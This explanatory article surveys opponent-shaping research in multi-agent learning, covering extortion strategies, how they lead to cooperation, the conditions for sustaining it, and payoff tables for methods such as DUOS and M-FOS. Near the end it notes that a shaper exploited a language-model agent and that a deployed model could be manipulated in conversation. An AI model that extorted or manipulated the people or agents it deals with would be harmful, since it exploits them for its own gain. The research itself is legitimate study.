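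Other methods need less information about the opponent. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) works through the other agent's beliefs instead of its parameters. LOQA and Advantage Alignment use estimates of how the other agent values its actions. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains, Advantage Alignment favours actions that help others when the game has been going better than expected for the agent, and actions that hurt them when it has been going worse. Advantage Alignment also works with more than two agents.

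M-FOS and SHAPER treat a series of games as one long game in which the other agent's learning is part of the environment, so an agent can learn to shape that learning by ordinary trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that M-FOS agents discovered a family of extortion strategies that theorists had identified only in the previous fifteen years.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

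Meulemans and colleagues found that extortion can be a step towards cooperation. When two agents that had learned to extort naive learners met and kept learning, both became cooperative. In the example, if each agent returns 60% of the other's cooperation, an agent that cooperates by one more unit loses 1 and gets back 0.6 units, which are worth 1.2. Both agents therefore gain by cooperating more.

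Agents trained only with other shapers never stopped defecting, because they no longer saw anyone learn. Groups that also included naive learners came to cooperate. The naive learners gave the shapers a reason to try extortion, and the shapers then pushed one another from extortion towards cooperation.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, shows that the naive learners don't have to be separate agents. The researchers trained small sequence models, neural networks that choose each move using the whole history of the current game. Such a model can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its parameters, which training updates between games.

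Each game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple agents with fixed strategies. Each simple agent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The learners weren't told which kind of partner they had.

Agents trained with either of two methods learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs. One method was A2C, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a model to predict moves and payoffs, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and shifts the agent's choices towards the moves that do better.

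Removing either of two features led to defection:

- **No fixed partners.** Agents that trained only against another learner had no need to work out whom they were facing.
- **Known partners.** Agents that were told their partner's type, and the exact strategy of any simple agent, didn't need to adapt during the game, so their partners had less opportunity to influence them.

To find out how cooperation arises, Weis and colleagues then separated the process into steps:

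1. They trained an agent only against simple partners. It learned to identify a partner's strategy and find a good response within a single game.
2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. In the payoffs used here, the PPI extorter earned about 1.9 a round and the A2C one about 2.25, where mutual cooperation pays 2.
3. They let two extorters play each other and keep learning. Each drew more cooperation from the other during a game, and training reinforced the change.

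The third step was reliable with PPI but not with A2C. Pairs of A2C extorters first moved towards cooperation but some later fell back to defection. Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI has stable points under certain conditions, but the proof doesn't show that agents cooperate at those points.

### How much the future has to matter

Learners can also reach cooperation without shaping. Geng and colleagues work out when ordinary reinforcement learners that remember the last round can sustain it. Let c be the cost of cooperating, b the benefit to the other agent, and δ the weight a learner gives to the next round compared with the current one.

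One stable strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both agents made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. An agent that defects once gains c now but loses b − c in the next round, when both defect, and then both return to cooperation. Cooperating is therefore better if δ(b − c) > c, or δ > c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, δ only has to exceed ¼. With the payoffs used here, b = 2 and c = 1, δ would have to exceed 1, so no learner that discounts the future can sustain this strategy.

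The permanent retaliation described earlier requires only δ > c/b, but is fragile when learners occasionally experiment. Tit-for-tat isn't stable under this analysis, because a learner that values the future enough does best to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player even after that player defects. Retaliating would lead to more defections. Tit-for-tat can still be a Nash equilibrium, which doesn't require best responses in situations that never arise, but learners that experiment do reach those situations.

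In simulations with b = 5 and δ = 0.999, learners that started by defecting moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Defection was also stable, but chance variation in the data helped them escape it. In another game, where cooperating is best if the other agent cooperates, learners escaped defection faster when they updated from smaller batches of data, which are noisier. Noise can also push agents out of cooperation, and the payoffs determine which happens more often.

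Cooperation is harder in larger groups. In one example, members contribute to a shared pool that multiplies contributions by 2.8 in good times and 1.2 in bad times, and each defector makes bad times more likely. Always contributing is stable only if the group has fewer than 2.8 + δ(2.8 − 1.2) members, which means at most four.

### Which partners the cooperation survives

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tested how shapers do against partners that learn differently. Their own method, DUOS, uses training to find an update rule that needs only the agent's own experience and payoffs. The table shows average payoffs per round in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1:

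| Pair | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS and DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| DUOS and LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| DUOS and naive | 3.96 | 0.90 |

DUOS agents cooperated with copies of themselves, including copies from separate training runs. But training credited each copy with the average of both payoffs, so self-interest alone may not explain the cooperation. Most pairs of different shapers got much lower payoffs than mutual cooperation would have given them. An agent that cooperates with copies of itself may therefore fail to cooperate with a competitor's agent.

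By the end of its games with DUOS, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16%. In replays with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so DUOS had gained the learner's cooperation by changing its strategy over time.

Some of the earlier results were also hard to reproduce. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method of Meulemans and colleagues, for which no code was available. Their version learned to shape naive learners but not to cooperate in mixed groups, where it scored 0.035 against a pass mark of 0.5. LOQA matched its published result in one of three runs with the paper's settings, and Advantage Alignment in none of six. These failures may reflect details of the rebuilt versions, but they suggest that cooperation is sensitive to how agents are trained.

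The experiments by Weis and colleagues support the same conclusion. Cooperation appeared when half of the games were against fixed partners and disappeared when none were. They didn't test other proportions, or games with more than two players.

### Is it good to be exploitable?

An agent that adapts gives others a reason to treat it well. In the example, agent 1 gains by returning cooperation only because agent 2 responds to it. In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, both changes that led to defection removed the need to adapt during a game. Even an exploited agent can benefit, so being exploitable can be read as a strength. The naive learner, for example, earned 1.46 against LOLA but 1.01 against another naive learner.

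But the same openness can leave an agent worse off than mutual defection would, as it did for the naive learner that earned 0.90 against DUOS. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found a larger gap in payoffs between language-model agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the shaper averaged 3.96 a round and its opponent 0.1.

The outcome depends largely on whether the exploiter can be influenced too. Extortion turned into cooperation when both agents kept learning, but the agent with frozen parameters continued to be exploited. A language model that adapts during a conversation, but whose parameters stay fixed after release, could be similarly vulnerable.

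Lee and colleagues' results for Chicken show how this can affect a whole population. In this game, two drivers head towards each other. They get 3 each if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. A DUOS rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma did not give way to M-FOS and earned only 0.11 a round against it. One trained on Chicken gave way and earned 0.98, while M-FOS earned almost 3.9.

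The more exploitable rule also averaged more across all opponents, 2.11 compared with 1.81. But by giving way, it raised M-FOS's average from 1.60 to 2.31. If users switched to whichever agent earned the most, they would choose M-FOS over this rule, but not over the one that did not give way.
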